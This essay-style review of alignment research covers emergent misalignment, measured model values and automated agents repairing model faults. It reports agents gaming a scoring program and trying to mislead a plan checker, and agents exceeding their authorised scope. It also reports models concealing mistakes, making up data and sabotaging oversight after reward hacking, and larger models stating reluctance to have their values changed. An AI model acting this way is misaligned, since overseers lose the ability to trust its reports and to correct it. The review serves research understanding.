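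They also looked for the cause inside the network. They used a tool that breaks a network's activity into about two million features, picked out the 1,000 that had increased most after fine-tuning, and narrowed these down to ten. The most influential was active in text about morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a similar pattern that existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

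Researchers don't agree on the full explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* presents the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so erosion can't fully explain the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

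Training on stories about villains doesn't seem to be enough to make a model misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most closely linked to the harmful features, and found stories of villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did.

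These experiments give Yudkowsky and Soares some support, because the first team trained a model to write insecure code and got much worse behaviour. But the model resembled a stock villain from human fiction more than something alien, which is what one would expect if models organise their behaviour around human characters. If so, developers may not have to teach each virtue separately, because training one part of a decent character could bring the rest with it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment from insecure code, at least on their test questions. However, an equally small amount of bad training can have the opposite effect.

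### What a life is worth to a language model

Other researchers have tried to measure models' values directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred and could answer only "A" or "B". They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ to fit the choices, using the formula

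P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average is one unit higher and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. GPT-4o would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, larger models were more averse to gaining power by force.

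The ten-to-one figure may come from a slight preference rather than strong contempt for Americans. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of N lives is a ln(N) + b, so every tenfold increase in lives adds the same amount, about 2.3a. If a is 0.1 and every σ is 1 (invented figures), a ten-to-one exchange rate requires a utility gap of only 0.23, and a model with that gap would choose one Japanese life over one American life 56% of the time.

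The preferences also depend on the model's task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose among 50 outcomes in a neutral setting and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

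Forcing a choice may also make a model appear to have preferences it doesn't have. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" when asked what they preferred, and they did so between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. "Depends" is a sensible answer to many moral questions, but such frequent use of these answers makes it very hard to believe any precise figure for how much a model values a human life.

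Mazeika and colleagues were right that the models' choices aren't random, but their method hasn't found a fixed final goal like that of Bostrom's paperclip machine. The broad order of the models' preferences is stable, which is mildly encouraging because they generally rank saving lives above receiving money. But a concern for people that shifts between an essay and a video script might shift further in a situation no one has tested.

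### Machines that correct other machines

The most hopeful result of 2026 comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on repairing ten faults in mostly small models. The faults included deception, power-seeking, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault for up to two days. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and then improved it.

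For each test, a separate program measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. The program combined the tests by multiplying the shares and taking a root, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. It also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

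For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untreated model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better in almost all the longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. That comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

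The agents mitigated sycophancy but did not remove it, achieving 23% and 29% of the possible improvement in two runs with the full set-up. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that checked its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

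Chen and colleagues stress that the agents need a test before they can improve anything. The agents' success is good evidence that developers can reduce faults they know how to measure. A lack of concern for people would be a very different fault if a machine much cleverer than its examiners concealed it, because they might not know how to measure it.

### How developers judge their newest systems

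In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, as low. The same month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Earlier in the year, both companies had disclosed incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority.

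A low risk rating doesn't mean that a model has good values, because risk also depends on what the model can do and how closely people watch it. Here the company was also judging its own product. OpenAI's decision is a little more informative, since the company gave up a planned release. It shows that testing can catch a problem before the public gets a model, and that one of the leading developers couldn't reliably make its newest system stay within set limits.

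OpenAI published six reports of concerning behaviour that September, including models concealing mistakes and making up data, with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* (2026) quotes the company's view that the industry hasn't solved alignment well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026) that both companies released more reports in October. He also describes the resignation of David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough.

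### Whether good values would survive self-improvement

Even if developers gave a model real concern for people, many generations of redesign would separate that model from a superintelligence in Good's intelligence explosion. Like Hinton's AI mother, a machine that cared about people would want to keep caring about them, so it would try to build successors that shared its concern.

A machine that wanted to pass on its concern for humans might not know how. It would face the same problem its makers did, with a successor more intelligent than itself. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing the concern on intact, and nobody could repair a failure, the concern would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten generations and a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. At 99.9% per generation, its chance of surviving a hundred would be about 90%. A careful machine might refuse to build a successor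 until it was confident of the result, but waiting would put it at a disadvantage against less careful machines.

Chen and colleagues tried something like one such step. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and some 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on their behavioural test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for only about 2,400 examples, but the gap in ability between Sonnet 5 and the model it helped train was small, and people had chosen the test.

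Self-improvement would also involve much more training in skills such as programming, which could unintentionally change an AI's values. Wang and colleagues found that a model rewarded for exploiting loopholes in real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would last through extensive further training of this sort. Developers could run that experiment on present models to learn whether good behaviour survives a large gain in skill, but people could still switch those models off.

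Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that larger models are less willing to accept changes to their values, judging by the models' stated preferences about the future. They add that this doesn't show that present models resist such changes. If the tendency is real and continues, it would help to preserve concern for people in a machine that had acquired it, but would equally help to preserve a mistake in its values. The makers of a superintelligence might not discover such a mistake until the machine no longer let them correct it.
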